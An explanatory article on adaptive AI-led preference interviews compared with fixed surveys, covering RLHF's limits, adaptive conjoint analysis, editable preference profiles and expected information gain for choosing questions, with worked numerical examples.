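# Adaptive Interviews for Eliciting Human Preferences, Compared with Fixed Surveys

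## What an adaptive preference interview is

An adaptive preference interview is a conversation in which an AI system asks a person what they want, chooses each question based on the earlier answers, and builds a description of the person's preferences as it goes. AI researchers use these interviews to learn how people want AI systems to behave, and companies use them to learn about customers. The usual alternative is a fixed survey, in which a researcher writes the questions in advance and asks everyone the same ones.

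Suppose a woman answers ten rating questions about how an AI assistant should treat private information. She gives 2 out of 5 to the item "The assistant should remember health details from earlier conversations". An AI interviewer then covers the same subject and asks why she chose that rating. She explains that she shares a tablet with her husband and doesn't want a diagnosis to pop up while he is using it. When the interviewer asks whether she would mind if only she could see it, she says she would find that useful. She objects to someone else seeing her health details, but a designer who had only her rating would think she objected to the assistant storing them, and would build one that forgets things she wants it to remember.

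The survey's author could have included a question about shared tablets, but only by anticipating that circumstance and every other one that might matter to somebody. Everyone would then have had to answer all the resulting questions. The advantage of fixed wording is that when a thousand people answer the same question, the average of their answers has a clear meaning, whereas a thousand different conversations are harder to combine.

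Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, compared the two formats in interviews with homeowners about windows and doors. Everyone used the same platform, spoke their answers aloud and covered the same topics. One group answered only predefined questions. For the other group, software transcribed each answer and passed it to a language model, together with the topic guide and the conversation so far, and the model either asked a follow-up or moved on to the next section. The adaptive interviews covered more themes but did not improve predictions of how participants would react to advertisements and other marketing material. The value of adaptive interviewing therefore depends a good deal on what the interview is for.

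### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as "subjective comparative evaluations", of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". "I'd rather the assistant forgot my diagnosis than showed it to my husband" is a preference in this sense, but "I care about privacy" is not, because it doesn't compare two options. A survey rating of 2 out of 5 isn't a comparison either, so whoever reads it has to guess what the respondent was weighing against what.

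A stated preference is what people report when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from what they do. The woman may say she dislikes the memory feature and still leave it switched on for a year. This doesn't show which preference is her real one, since she may never have found the switch. Interviews collect stated preferences, even when the interviewer asks her to choose between two imaginary situations, because she doesn't have to live with the one she picks.

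In an adaptive interview, the interviewer works out the next question during the conversation. Fixed surveys can also adapt to a small degree. Pollsters have long used branching questionnaires, in which every branch is written beforehand. The American National Election Study, for example, asks people which party they identify with, then asks only those who answer "Democrat" whether they would call themselves a strong Democrat. This approach doesn't scale. Montgomery and Cutler (2013) point out in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys* that a questionnaire that asks each person just eleven two-way questions would need more than a thousand prewritten branches.

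The interview produces a shared model, which is the interviewer's account of the person's preferences in a form the person can inspect and correct. It also produces underlying principles, which are general rules or values that each explain several of the person's answers and predict answers to new cases. In the example, one might be "health information may go anywhere that only I can see". If that principle is right, a designer can also use it to decide how to handle a lock-screen notification, which neither the survey nor the interview mentioned.

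### What ratings of model outputs leave out

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human preferences and values. Any method for doing this needs a record of those preferences. For language models, the standard way to collect and use this record is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then use its predictions as the reward while training the language model further.

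A choice between two answers is quick to give and easy to compute with, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that it doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer, how strongly, whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good, or what they wanted that neither answer contained. They also note that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model trained on such choices, it asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then reduced their judgments to a single reward signal.

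To see what people would say with more room, the two researchers analysed 1,500 written responses from people in 75 countries, who had described in two to five sentences how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But the respondents who asked for truthfulness disagreed on what it meant. Some wanted sourced claims, some expert opinion, and some a model that voices unpopular views. A reward model that has learned only that people like truthful answers cannot satisfy all of them. Many respondents also distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request, which people cannot express by choosing between two answers.

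The responses averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read them as "top of mind" preferences. Sorting them into values also took judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately. The findings support free text over ratings, but because everyone answered the same question, they leave open whether follow-ups would add anything. They do suggest where an interviewer could follow up, such as when someone writes only "it should be truthful".

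Some critics see a more basic problem than the format of the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. It argues that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values, and that a single utility scale hides the possibility that some values can't be traded off against each other. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat preferences, and the values that shape them, as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

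An adaptive interview answers part of this, because it can record a person's reasons and her refusal to make a trade-off, and it produces a separate account for each person. It does not answer the main proposal of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which is that developers should align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences. Someone who accepts that proposal could still use interviews as evidence about what those standards should be, but even a perfect record of what one user wants would no longer settle how the system should treat her.

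### Effort against accuracy

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways of telling a machine what you want by two features. The first is whether the method is passive, meaning the person specifies everything at once, or interactive, meaning later questions can depend on earlier answers. The second is whether the person labels examples or writes freely.

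| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Supervised learning: the person labels or rates a batch of cases | Active learning: an algorithm picks, from a fixed pool, the case whose label would be most informative |
| **Free text** | Prompting: the person writes a description of what they want | Generative active task elicitation: a language model puts questions of its own to the person |

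Ratings of model outputs belong in the top left cell. An adaptive interview belongs in the bottom right, which Li and colleagues found empty when they drew the grid. They call this method generative active task elicitation (GATE). A fixed survey with open-ended questions isn't on their list, but it fits best at the bottom left. Comparing a rating survey with an adaptive interview changes both the answer format and whether the questions adapt, so if the interview does better, the free text may be the reason. Deng and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because both of its groups answered open questions.

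Li and colleagues also state what a good method should achieve. They look for the questioning procedure that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{E}(H_f)}\Big[\alpha\, C(s)+\beta\, A\big(f,\hat f(s)\big)\Big]$$

The function $f$ represents a person's preferences. Given a case $x$, such as a news article, it returns the person's judgement of that case. $H_f$ is the person who has those preferences. The elicitation policy $\mathcal{E}$ is the procedure that decides what to ask, and using it with the person produces a specification $s$. For a fixed survey, $s$ is the completed form, and for an interview, it is the transcript. A learning algorithm then uses $s$ to produce $\hat f(s)$, a model that is meant to return the same judgements as $f$.

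$C(s)$ is the effort the person spends producing the specification, which one might measure by the number of words typed. $A(f,\hat f(s))$ is the distance between the person's judgements and the model's. (Li and colleagues call it a measure of alignment, which is confusing because lower is better.) One way to compute it is to average the gap between the two judgements over many cases: $A(f,\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort and disagreement matter relative to each other. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs at the front average over the people who might be questioned and over the transcripts that the procedure might produce with the same person.

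Suppose a ten-question survey takes 2 minutes and yields a model that disagrees with the person on 30% of new cases, while an interview takes 10 minutes and reduces disagreement to 20%. Let $\alpha$ be 1 per minute. If $\beta$ is 100, the survey scores 2 + 30 = 32 and the interview scores 10 + 20 = 30, so the interview's lower score makes it the better choice. If $\beta$ is 50, the survey is better, with a score of 17 against the interview's 20. The two scores are equal when $\beta$ is 80. Eight more minutes of someone's time is probably too much to ask for a system that recommends articles, but probably not for one that will handle their medical records.

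In practice, researchers can compare methods without choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Li and colleagues held the cost term roughly constant by giving each participant five minutes, whatever the method, and then compared the accuracy of the resulting models.

In the formula, $C$ covers the respondent's effort but not the money and labour spent building the interview. Because $A$ is an average over cases, a model that is right about everyday matters but badly wrong about a rare, serious one can still score well, unless the evaluator chooses the cases or the distance to account for such errors. The formula also assumes that $f$ exists before the first question and does not change during the interview, although there is evidence that an interview can change people's opinions.

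### Before language models

Market researchers were running adaptive interviews by computer in the 1970s. Richard Johnson, who developed the best-known method, describes its origins in *History of ACA* (2001). In the late 1960s, a manufacturer wanted to know how buyers would react to any possible change in a product with 28 features. Johnson used a form of what is now called conjoint analysis, which assumes that each feature has a value to the buyer, called a part-worth, and that the product's total value is the sum of its part-worths. To estimate the part-worths, he gave respondents 42 tables, each covering two features, and had them rank every combination in each table. Many coped by ranking mechanically, row by row or column by column.

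Simple choices were easier, such as whether you would rather have a $1,000 laptop that weighs 7 pounds or a $2,000 laptop that weighs 3. A table with three prices and three weights allows 36 such pairs, but anyone would rather pay less and carry less, so 27 of them don't need to be asked. Two well-chosen questions from the remaining nine can sometimes settle the other seven. Once Johnson had an Apple II, he wrote a program that picked questions to reduce the uncertainty in the part-worths and updated its estimates after every answer. One respondent compared the experience to a game of chess. Johnson's company released the software in 1985 as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. It became the most widely used conjoint technique of the 1990s, according to Sawtooth Software's *What Is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis?*

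This gave researchers a running estimate of one person's preferences, which they could use to choose what to ask that person next. They still had to list the features beforehand, and Johnson describes how this can distort the estimate. If a researcher treats durability and reliability as separate features, a respondent asked to give up some durability for a lower price may assume that reliability will fall too, and the format gives the respondent no way to explain this.

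Toubia, Simester and Hauser (2002), in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, tackled the problem of having too many features and too few questions. Their method represents each set of part-worths a person might have as a point inside a solid shape. Each answer shrinks the shape by ruling out some of the points, and the program looks for the question likely to shrink it fastest. With 20 unknown part-worths and only 12 answers, many combinations remain possible, but the remaining shape may be small enough to show which features matter most. In simulations, no method performed best in every case. The same researchers then extended the approach from ratings to choices among products. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003) describes its use with 354 people to redesign a university's executive education programmes.

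Educational testing developed adaptive questions separately. Lord (1972) surveyed the theory of tests tailored to the individual in *Individualized Testing and Item Characteristic Curve Theory*. A computerised adaptive test draws on a bank of questions whose difficulty the testers have already measured. It gives each person questions they have about an even chance of getting right, because the examiner learns nothing from an answer that was certain in advance. Weiss and Şahin (2024) report in *Computerized Adaptive Testing* that adaptive tests are typically at least 50% shorter at the same precision. In one case they cite, an average of 30 questions from a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with scores from the full set, and cut the time from 115 minutes to 22.

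Adaptation can't be expected to shorten a preference interview as much as it shortens a test. An adaptive test places a person on a scale that researchers have already validated, and Montgomery and Cutler acknowledge that the method assumes researchers aren't interested in the individual answers. An interview about privacy is meant to collect those answers, and no one has established that attitudes to shared tablets and medical records fall on a single scale.

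Around 2000, computer scientists designed interviews that chose questions to improve a particular decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this approach to prenatal testing, where the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors often gave every woman over 35 the same recommendation. The program instead started from a probability distribution over what women like the patient tend to want, asked whichever question would most improve the recommendation, and stopped once further questions were unlikely to help much. Each question asked the woman to weigh a certain outcome against a gamble. In a test on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, the program needed only two to four questions on average at the looser of two stopping thresholds,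 depending on the woman's age, even though the model contained 108 possible outcomes. No woman took the adaptive interview itself, so the test gives little evidence of how people would cope with the questions.

Preference elicitation advanced when an interviewer no longer had to learn everything about a person's preferences, only enough to advise her. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) then gave each question an explicit penalty for burdens such as the mental effort of answering it, and weighed that penalty against the quality of the final decision. Li and colleagues' formula, a weighted sum of effort and error, represents much the same trade-off.

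All of these methods required someone to define the features, the question bank or the outcomes before the interviews began, and to restrict answers to a form that a program could score. Language models removed both requirements. In the first version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the topic and the conversation so far, and told it to ask an informative question. The model could invent an example for the person to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. The researchers then predicted the person's judgement of a new case by giving GPT-4 the transcript and the case and asking for the probability of a yes.

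Among the older methods, Johnson's program kept an explicit estimate of every part-worth, and the marketing executives who tried it on his Apple computer could see their own values on the screen at the end. Chajewska and colleagues could calculate the value of asking another question. A language model that has only been told to ask something informative does neither. Its specification of a person's preferences is a transcript, and the woman with the shared tablet could read all of hers without learning what the system had concluded about her.

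## Choosing what the interview builds and who can correct it

A system can store what it has learned about a person as a transcript, numerical weights, a set of predicted answers or a short written profile. The table below shows the preference of the woman with the shared tablet in all four forms, with invented numbers.

| Form | Her preference | After a new answer | How she can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
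| **Weights on named features** | Assistant remembers my health details: +1. Someone else could see them: −3. | A program refits the weights | She changes a weight, if the system presents it in words |
| **Probabilities of future answers** | "Remember my diagnosis if only I can see it?" Yes: 90%. "Show it on the lock screen?" Yes: 5%. | A program recalculates the chance of every other answer | She answers more questions |
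| **Written profile** | "Wants the assistant to remember health details, provided nobody else can see them. Shares a tablet with her husband." | A language model rewrites the text | She edits the text |
| **Transcript** | The whole conversation, including the tablet and the husband | The software adds the new exchange at the end | She adds a statement, but can't see what a model will conclude from it |

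The weights add up like Johnson's part-worths, and a program converts the difference $d$ between two options' totals into a probability with the usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. An assistant that remembers her health details and might show them to her husband scores 1 − 3 = −2, while one that forgets them scores 0. The difference of −2 gives a 12% chance that she picks the one that remembers. If nobody else can see the details, the difference is +1 and the chance rises to 73%.

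Of these forms, only weights directly express how much of one thing a person would give up for another. But they cover only the features somebody has named, so a list that leaves out who can see her details would produce the forgetful assistant again. Weights also omit her reasons and any refusal to make a trade-off.

Wang and Zollo (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, train a language model to simulate how someone would answer questions they haven't been asked yet, without describing the person. They treat the spread of those answers as the system's uncertainty. This is convenient for choosing the next question and needs no list of features. But a designer can't learn from a 5% chance of "yes" to the lock screen that the problem is the interviewee's husband. The interviewee could object to the prediction, but the system gives her no statement about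 herself to correct.

A written profile can record a reason and a condition, such as "provided nobody else can see them", but it is vague about degree. A transcript keeps her exact words, but a language model has to reinterpret them for every prediction. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses such a dialogue to build a reward model for each person.

### How much a written profile loses

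In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used datasets in which many people had rated the same kind of thing, such as whether a comment was toxic or an action immoral. A language model condensed some of each person's ratings into a short profile of their values. The researchers then trained a second model to predict that person's other ratings from the profile. For comparison, they also trained it to predict them from the raw ratings, from demographics, or without any personal information.

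They defined the information in a description $A$ as the improvement it brings:

$$I(A)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,A)$$

$Y$ is the person's rating and $X$ is the item they rated. $H$ is the average prediction error, with confident mistakes penalized most heavily. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no personal information, 0.80 with the raw ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The raw ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the information in the raw ratings. In the four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. Demographics carried little information except in a survey of American political opinions.

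The profiles also changed the predictions in ways that made sense. Given two profiles and two sets of predicted answers, another language model matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. For instance, it had to work out who would call refusing a vaccine moral, someone who puts individual liberty first or someone who puts the collective good first.

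Several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may pick one arbitrarily. An interviewer has an advantage because it can ask the person which values explain their ratings.

Predicting ratings is easier than producing an assistant that people like better. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated AI responses two years earlier and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. When participants chose among the four first replies, they chose the model whose prompt included a written description of them 17.7% of the time, less often than a generic model (22.0%). A model trained on everyone's earlier ratings was chosen 28.5% of the time. The model chosen most often (31.8%) also had a learned code for each participant, a string of numbers that nobody can read.

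The model with the written description may have done worse partly because it gave the shortest replies, and participants tended to choose long ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. The personal code improved results only slightly beyond training on everybody's ratings. So the experiment gives a designer some reason to doubt that putting a profile in a prompt will please users, but only weak grounds for preferring a form of profile that people can't read.

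### What makes a model shared

A model is shared when the person can see its inferences and reject or edit them, and those edits change later predictions. Many recommendation systems don't meet the first condition because they represent each user as a list of unlabeled numbers. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) contrasts these lists with written profiles, where a user can delete a dislike that the system inferred wrongly or add an interest in horror films.

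A system can easily let users edit a profile without the edits changing its recommendations. According to *SteerEval* (2026), earlier work on written profiles largely assumed that editing the text would change the recommendations. *CLEAR* (2026) connects an editable profile to an existing recommender, gives the user's explicit edits precedence over the system's inferences, and measures how the parts of the recommender respond.

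Precedence matters because the system keeps learning after the edit. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) includes a prompt for updating a profile after a wrong prediction. It tells a language model to work out the mistake, combine the new preferences with the old ones and remove whatever conflicts. If the woman had written "never show my diagnosis on the lock screen" and then tapped the wrong button, such an update could delete her instruction. To prevent that, the system has to track which lines she wrote herself.

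Her edits shouldn't bind her forever either, though evidence suggests that general statements last fairly well. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave. Of these participants, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% edited it, though most edits were small. Participants also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from what they told it (an average of 74 out of 100) than from inferences about them (53).

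### Editing weights in ordinary language

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct numerical weights without seeing any numbers. They started with an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a language model produces to represent a piece of text. A program can't reliably estimate 4,096 separate weights from a few choices, and people couldn't interpret that many anyway. The researchers therefore had a language model suggest why someone might choose each option in 100 pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy and efficiency for moral dilemmas, or humour and emotional depth for films. The researchers then found the direction in the embedding that corresponded to each dimension.

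In two preregistered experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 each made 20 choices between films. Some only made choices. The others also saw three inferences for each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Half of these participants could affirm or remove each inference, and the other half could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

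The program then looked for the weights $\theta$ that made this expression smallest:

$$-\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options in choice $t$ on the ten dimensions, $y_t$ is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the formula above that turns differences into probabilities. The first term penalises weights that make the person's choices unlikely. The second keeps the weights small, so that a handful of choices can't produce extreme ones. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, the average of the person's responses to the inferences, rescaled to match the weights.

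$\mu$ determines how much a person's corrections count. At zero, they have no effect. Above zero, the program weighs them against her choices, so someone who removes "loves action films" but keeps choosing action films may still end up with a positive weight on action. In *CLEAR*, by contrast, the explicit edit takes precedence. Weighing corrections against choices seems reasonable for a film recommender, but someone who has told an assistant not to reveal her diagnosis would expect that instruction to take precedence.

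Before any corrections, using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions improved predictions of choices left out of the fitting by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The next table shows what the corrections added, in percentage points. The first column of results uses settings that the researchers tuned after the experiment on some participants and tested on others. The second uses the settings in place during the experiment.

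| Corrections | Tuned settings | Original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) |

Corrections can improve predictions, but a designer who guesses the value of $\mu$ may gain little from them. The corrections helped most after the first few choices, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated. This is encouraging for interviews, which can collect only a few answers.

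Participants preferred the summary that used their corrections in all four cases, including the one where accuracy didn't improve. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a similar finding from music recommendation, where how well a profile seemed to represent people correlated only weakly with how well it worked. A person's approval of her profile is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on held-out choices.

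The method also lets people correct their position on a dimension but not add or split dimensions. Its privacy dimension for moral dilemmas is a single scale from "Public" to "Private", so the woman can't explain that she trusts the assistant with her diagnosis but doesn't want it mentioned in front of her husband. Johnson's respondents had the same problem with durability and reliability. A language model now writes the list of features, but people still have to answer in terms of that list.

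### When the model infers values from conversation

People often don't mention things that matter to them, and a system has to decide how to interpret that silence. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot called Day over several weeks. The researchers told the chatbot to behave like a curious friend and gave it no instructions about values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each and also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and security. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave its reasoning for every item.

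When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 chose the one based on their own questionnaire answers and 5 chose the model's. The model matched people's answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two answers picked at random from such a scale are within one point of each other 44% of the time, which makes the second figure less impressive. The questionnaire was also an imperfect standard, since one participant who preferred the model's chart realised she had misread some of the questions.

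The model's clearest mistakes came from treating topics a person hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read the model's explanation, he agreed with it. Yun and colleagues regard this as a case of someone giving up his own view because the explanation was fluent.

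The choice of form affects how easily this happens. A weight of zero can mean that the person doesn't care or that the subject never came up. Wojtowicz and colleagues' $\bar\theta$ has this ambiguity, because a dimension the person never saw counts as zero. A system that stores probabilities can represent ignorance by spreading them across the possible answers. A written profile can include the words "not discussed" if the designer has told the language model to write them.

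People also need to see the evidence behind an inference. The model rated another participant as uninterested in wealth, citing among other things a cheap kebab he'd had for lunch. He found this "super forced". Had he seen only the rating, he might have wondered whether it was right. Yun and colleagues recommend linking each inference to the messages behind it, showing how uncertain it is, giving reasons for and against it, and asking people for their own view first. The study did not test these proposals. Its participants judged the model's inferences but could not change its later predictions, so they did not have a shared model by the definition above.

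### Why correct priorities can miss the next choice

A profile may predict a person's choices badly even after she has read, corrected and sincerely approved it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses, including factuality, helpfulness and creativity. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually seeing several answers to the same prompt.

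Answer length was the strongest influence the researchers found on the ratings, although the survey hadn't mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings also raised ratings, and refusals lowered them.

The researchers then checked whether people gave more credit for the qualities they had called important. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. On this measure, stated priorities made no detectable difference. The researchers also scored each model by how factual, helpful or creative other participants had found it. When the qualities were measured this way, people did give higher ratings to models strong on the qualities they prioritised. Their stated priorities were therefore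 informative about qualities as readers perceive them, which a program can't easily extract from the text.

Specific requests were easier to use. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less credit for length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave more. This difference was not visible in how they prioritized the seven qualities.

Personal information did little to improve prediction. A model that used none put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. The most useful kinds of personal information added 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of people in general.

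A true statement about what matters most to someone can lead to a wrong prediction of what they will choose. Suppose a woman gives accuracy a weight of 3 and length a weight of 1, so accuracy matters most to her. One answer is more accurate by 0.1 units, and the other is longer by 1 unit. Accuracy contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in favour of the first answer, and length contributes 1 × 1 = 1 in favour of the second, so she will probably choose the second. With the same difference in length, accuracy would have decided her choice only if the answers had differed more in accuracy.

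Several patterns in the study make such misses more likely. Participants gave factuality an average importance of 89 out of 100 and helpfulness 90, so learning that someone cares about them barely distinguishes her from anyone else. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so a person may choose the long answer because she values accuracy. The effect of length was larger when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

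Inferring preferences from people's choices is also difficult. Chen and colleagues found signs of stable differences in how much people value length and some other features. But the typical participant had only six conversations, and when the researchers estimated these weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76.

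These were mostly short answers from 2023 models, with a median of 57 words, and length may matter differently when the alternative is a three-page reply. The results also concern which of several answers someone likes best. A designer choosing between two drafts of a reply to the woman would learn more by asking how long she likes her answers than by asking what principle she holds, but he needs to know the principle to decide whether an assistant may store a diagnosis.

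## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Most people will answer only so many questions before they lose interest, so an interviewer has to choose its questions carefully. A good question has an answer that the interviewer can't already guess and that would change its account of what the person wants. Statisticians measure this with expected information gain, which Dennis Lindley set out in 1956. It is the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring, and an interviewer can compute it before asking the question.

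### What a question is worth

Suppose people tell an assistant things in confidence, and its designer wants to know when a particular woman thinks it may pass them on. He has narrowed her view down to three possible rules: never, only to prevent serious harm, or whenever the benefits outweigh the costs. (An interviewer usually has to work out such candidates for itself, but assume here that it already has them.)

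Before the first question, the interviewer has no reason to favour any rule, so it gives each a prior probability of 1/3. It can ask two questions. Question A is whether the assistant may pass on something told in confidence when somebody's life is in danger, and question B is whether it may do so when that would save a friend money. The interviewer also needs a likelihood for each answer, the probability that she would give that answer if she held a particular rule.

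| Rule | Prior | Chance of yes to A (a life is in danger) | Chance of yes to B (a friend would save money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Only to prevent serious harm** | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Whenever benefits outweigh costs** | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the likelihoods is 0 or 1, because people misread questions and make exceptions to their own rules.

Once she answers, the interviewer updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

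$$P(r\mid y)=\frac{P(r)\,P(y\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r')\,P(y\mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is a rule and $y$ is her answer. The top line multiplies the rule's prior by the likelihood of her answer, and the bottom line rescales the results so they add up to 1. If she says yes to A, "never" drops to 2.6% and the other two rules rise to 48.7% each. If she says no, "never" rises to about 90% and the others fall to about 5% each.

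We can measure how much the interviewer learned from either answer by how much it reduced uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, $H=-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Three equally likely rules have an entropy of 1.585 bits, which falls to 1.146 bits after a yes to A and to 0.549 after a no.

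The interviewer doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over both. The chance of a yes is the average of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, or 0.65. The expected entropy after the question is therefore 0.65 × 1.146 + 0.35 × 0.549 = 0.937 bits. Expected information gain is the prior entropy minus this figure:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(R)-\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(R\mid y,q)$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question and $R$ is the unknown rule. Question A yields 1.585 − 0.937 = 0.648 bits. Question B yields the same amount because it separates the last rule from the other two, just as A separates the first. The interviewer may therefore start with either question.

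The value of asking B next depends on her answer to A. If she says yes, nearly all the remaining doubt is between the last two rules, which B can settle, so B is worth 0.71 bits, more than at the start. If she says no, she almost certainly holds the first rule. The interviewer can then guess that she will also say no to B, so B is worth only 0.16 bits.

A fixed survey asks B whatever the answer to A. If it surveys 1,000 people like her and the probabilities in the table are right, about 350 will say no to A, and the researcher will learn very little from their answers to B. An interviewer that skips B for those 350 people asks 1,650 questions instead of 2,000 and still collects 95% of the information. It could instead ask them about a second life-or-death case, which would yield 0.29 bits per person, nearly twice as much as B, because the main thing left to find out is whether they said no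 to A by mistake.

With only two possible questions, a branching questionnaire could reduce the number asked just as well, but with dozens the interviewer needs to calculate which one to ask next. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) extends this calculation to choosing whom to ask as well.

The same quantity can be computed from the answers instead of the rules. It equals the current uncertainty about her answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the interviewer knew her rule. For question A that is 0.934 − 0.286, which again gives 0.648. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the subtraction matters, using a game of 20 Questions in which the player tries to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" splits the candidates about evenly and has a clear answer for each, so it is worth 0.80 bits in the paper's illustration. The answer to "Does this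 person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as hard to predict, but it would stay hard to predict even if the player knew who the person was, so that question is worth only 0.01 bits. The answer to a vague question such as "Do you value balance?" would also stay hard to predict even if the interviewer knew her rule, so an interviewer that asks whatever it is least sure about would waste time on it.

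### Asking about the choices that matter

A question can yield a lot of information that isn't useful. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) point out that asking a job candidate whether she would relocate and asking whether she prefers coffee to tea can each yield one bit, but a recruiter cares only about the answer on relocation.

Expected predictive information gain, a variant that researchers in active learning proposed in 2023, deals with this by scoring a question on what it tells about particular target choices:

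$$\mathrm{EPIG}(q)=H(Y^{*})-\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,H(Y^{*}\mid y,q)$$

$Y^{*}$ is the person's answer in a target case, and with several targets one averages over them. Suppose the designer's assistant will work only in emergencies, so he only needs to predict whether the woman would let it speak up in a new life-or-death case. If that case has the same likelihoods as question A, then A gives 0.49 bits of information about her answer and B only 0.13, although they were equally informative about her rule. B mostly reveals whether she would break a confidence for an ordinary benefit, a choice this assistant will never face.

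The drawback is that somebody has to list the targets first. De Lima and Yang argue that open-ended interviews often have no such list, and that a checklist leaves no room for surprises, such as a candidate mentioning that she once worked at NASA. Expected predictive information gain does not score a question higher for turning up a consideration that no target covers. It suits an interviewer that has to predict known kinds of choice, but would do little for a designer who hasn't yet heard about the shared tablet.

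### Leaving the choice to a language model

There are three broad ways to build an interviewer that picks its own questions.

| Design | Who or what writes the questions | How it picks the next one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | A language model | The same model decides | Nobody can say what the choice is based on |
| **Explicit selection** | Usually researchers, in advance | A program calculates information gain | It can ask only what is in the question bank |
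| **Hybrid** | A language model | A program calculates information gain | The calculation relies on the model's guesses about people |

Prompting takes the least work. Li and colleagues used it with GPT-4 and, in the first version of their paper, concluded only that it was "(sometimes)" more accurate and less effort than the alternatives. They suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty later.

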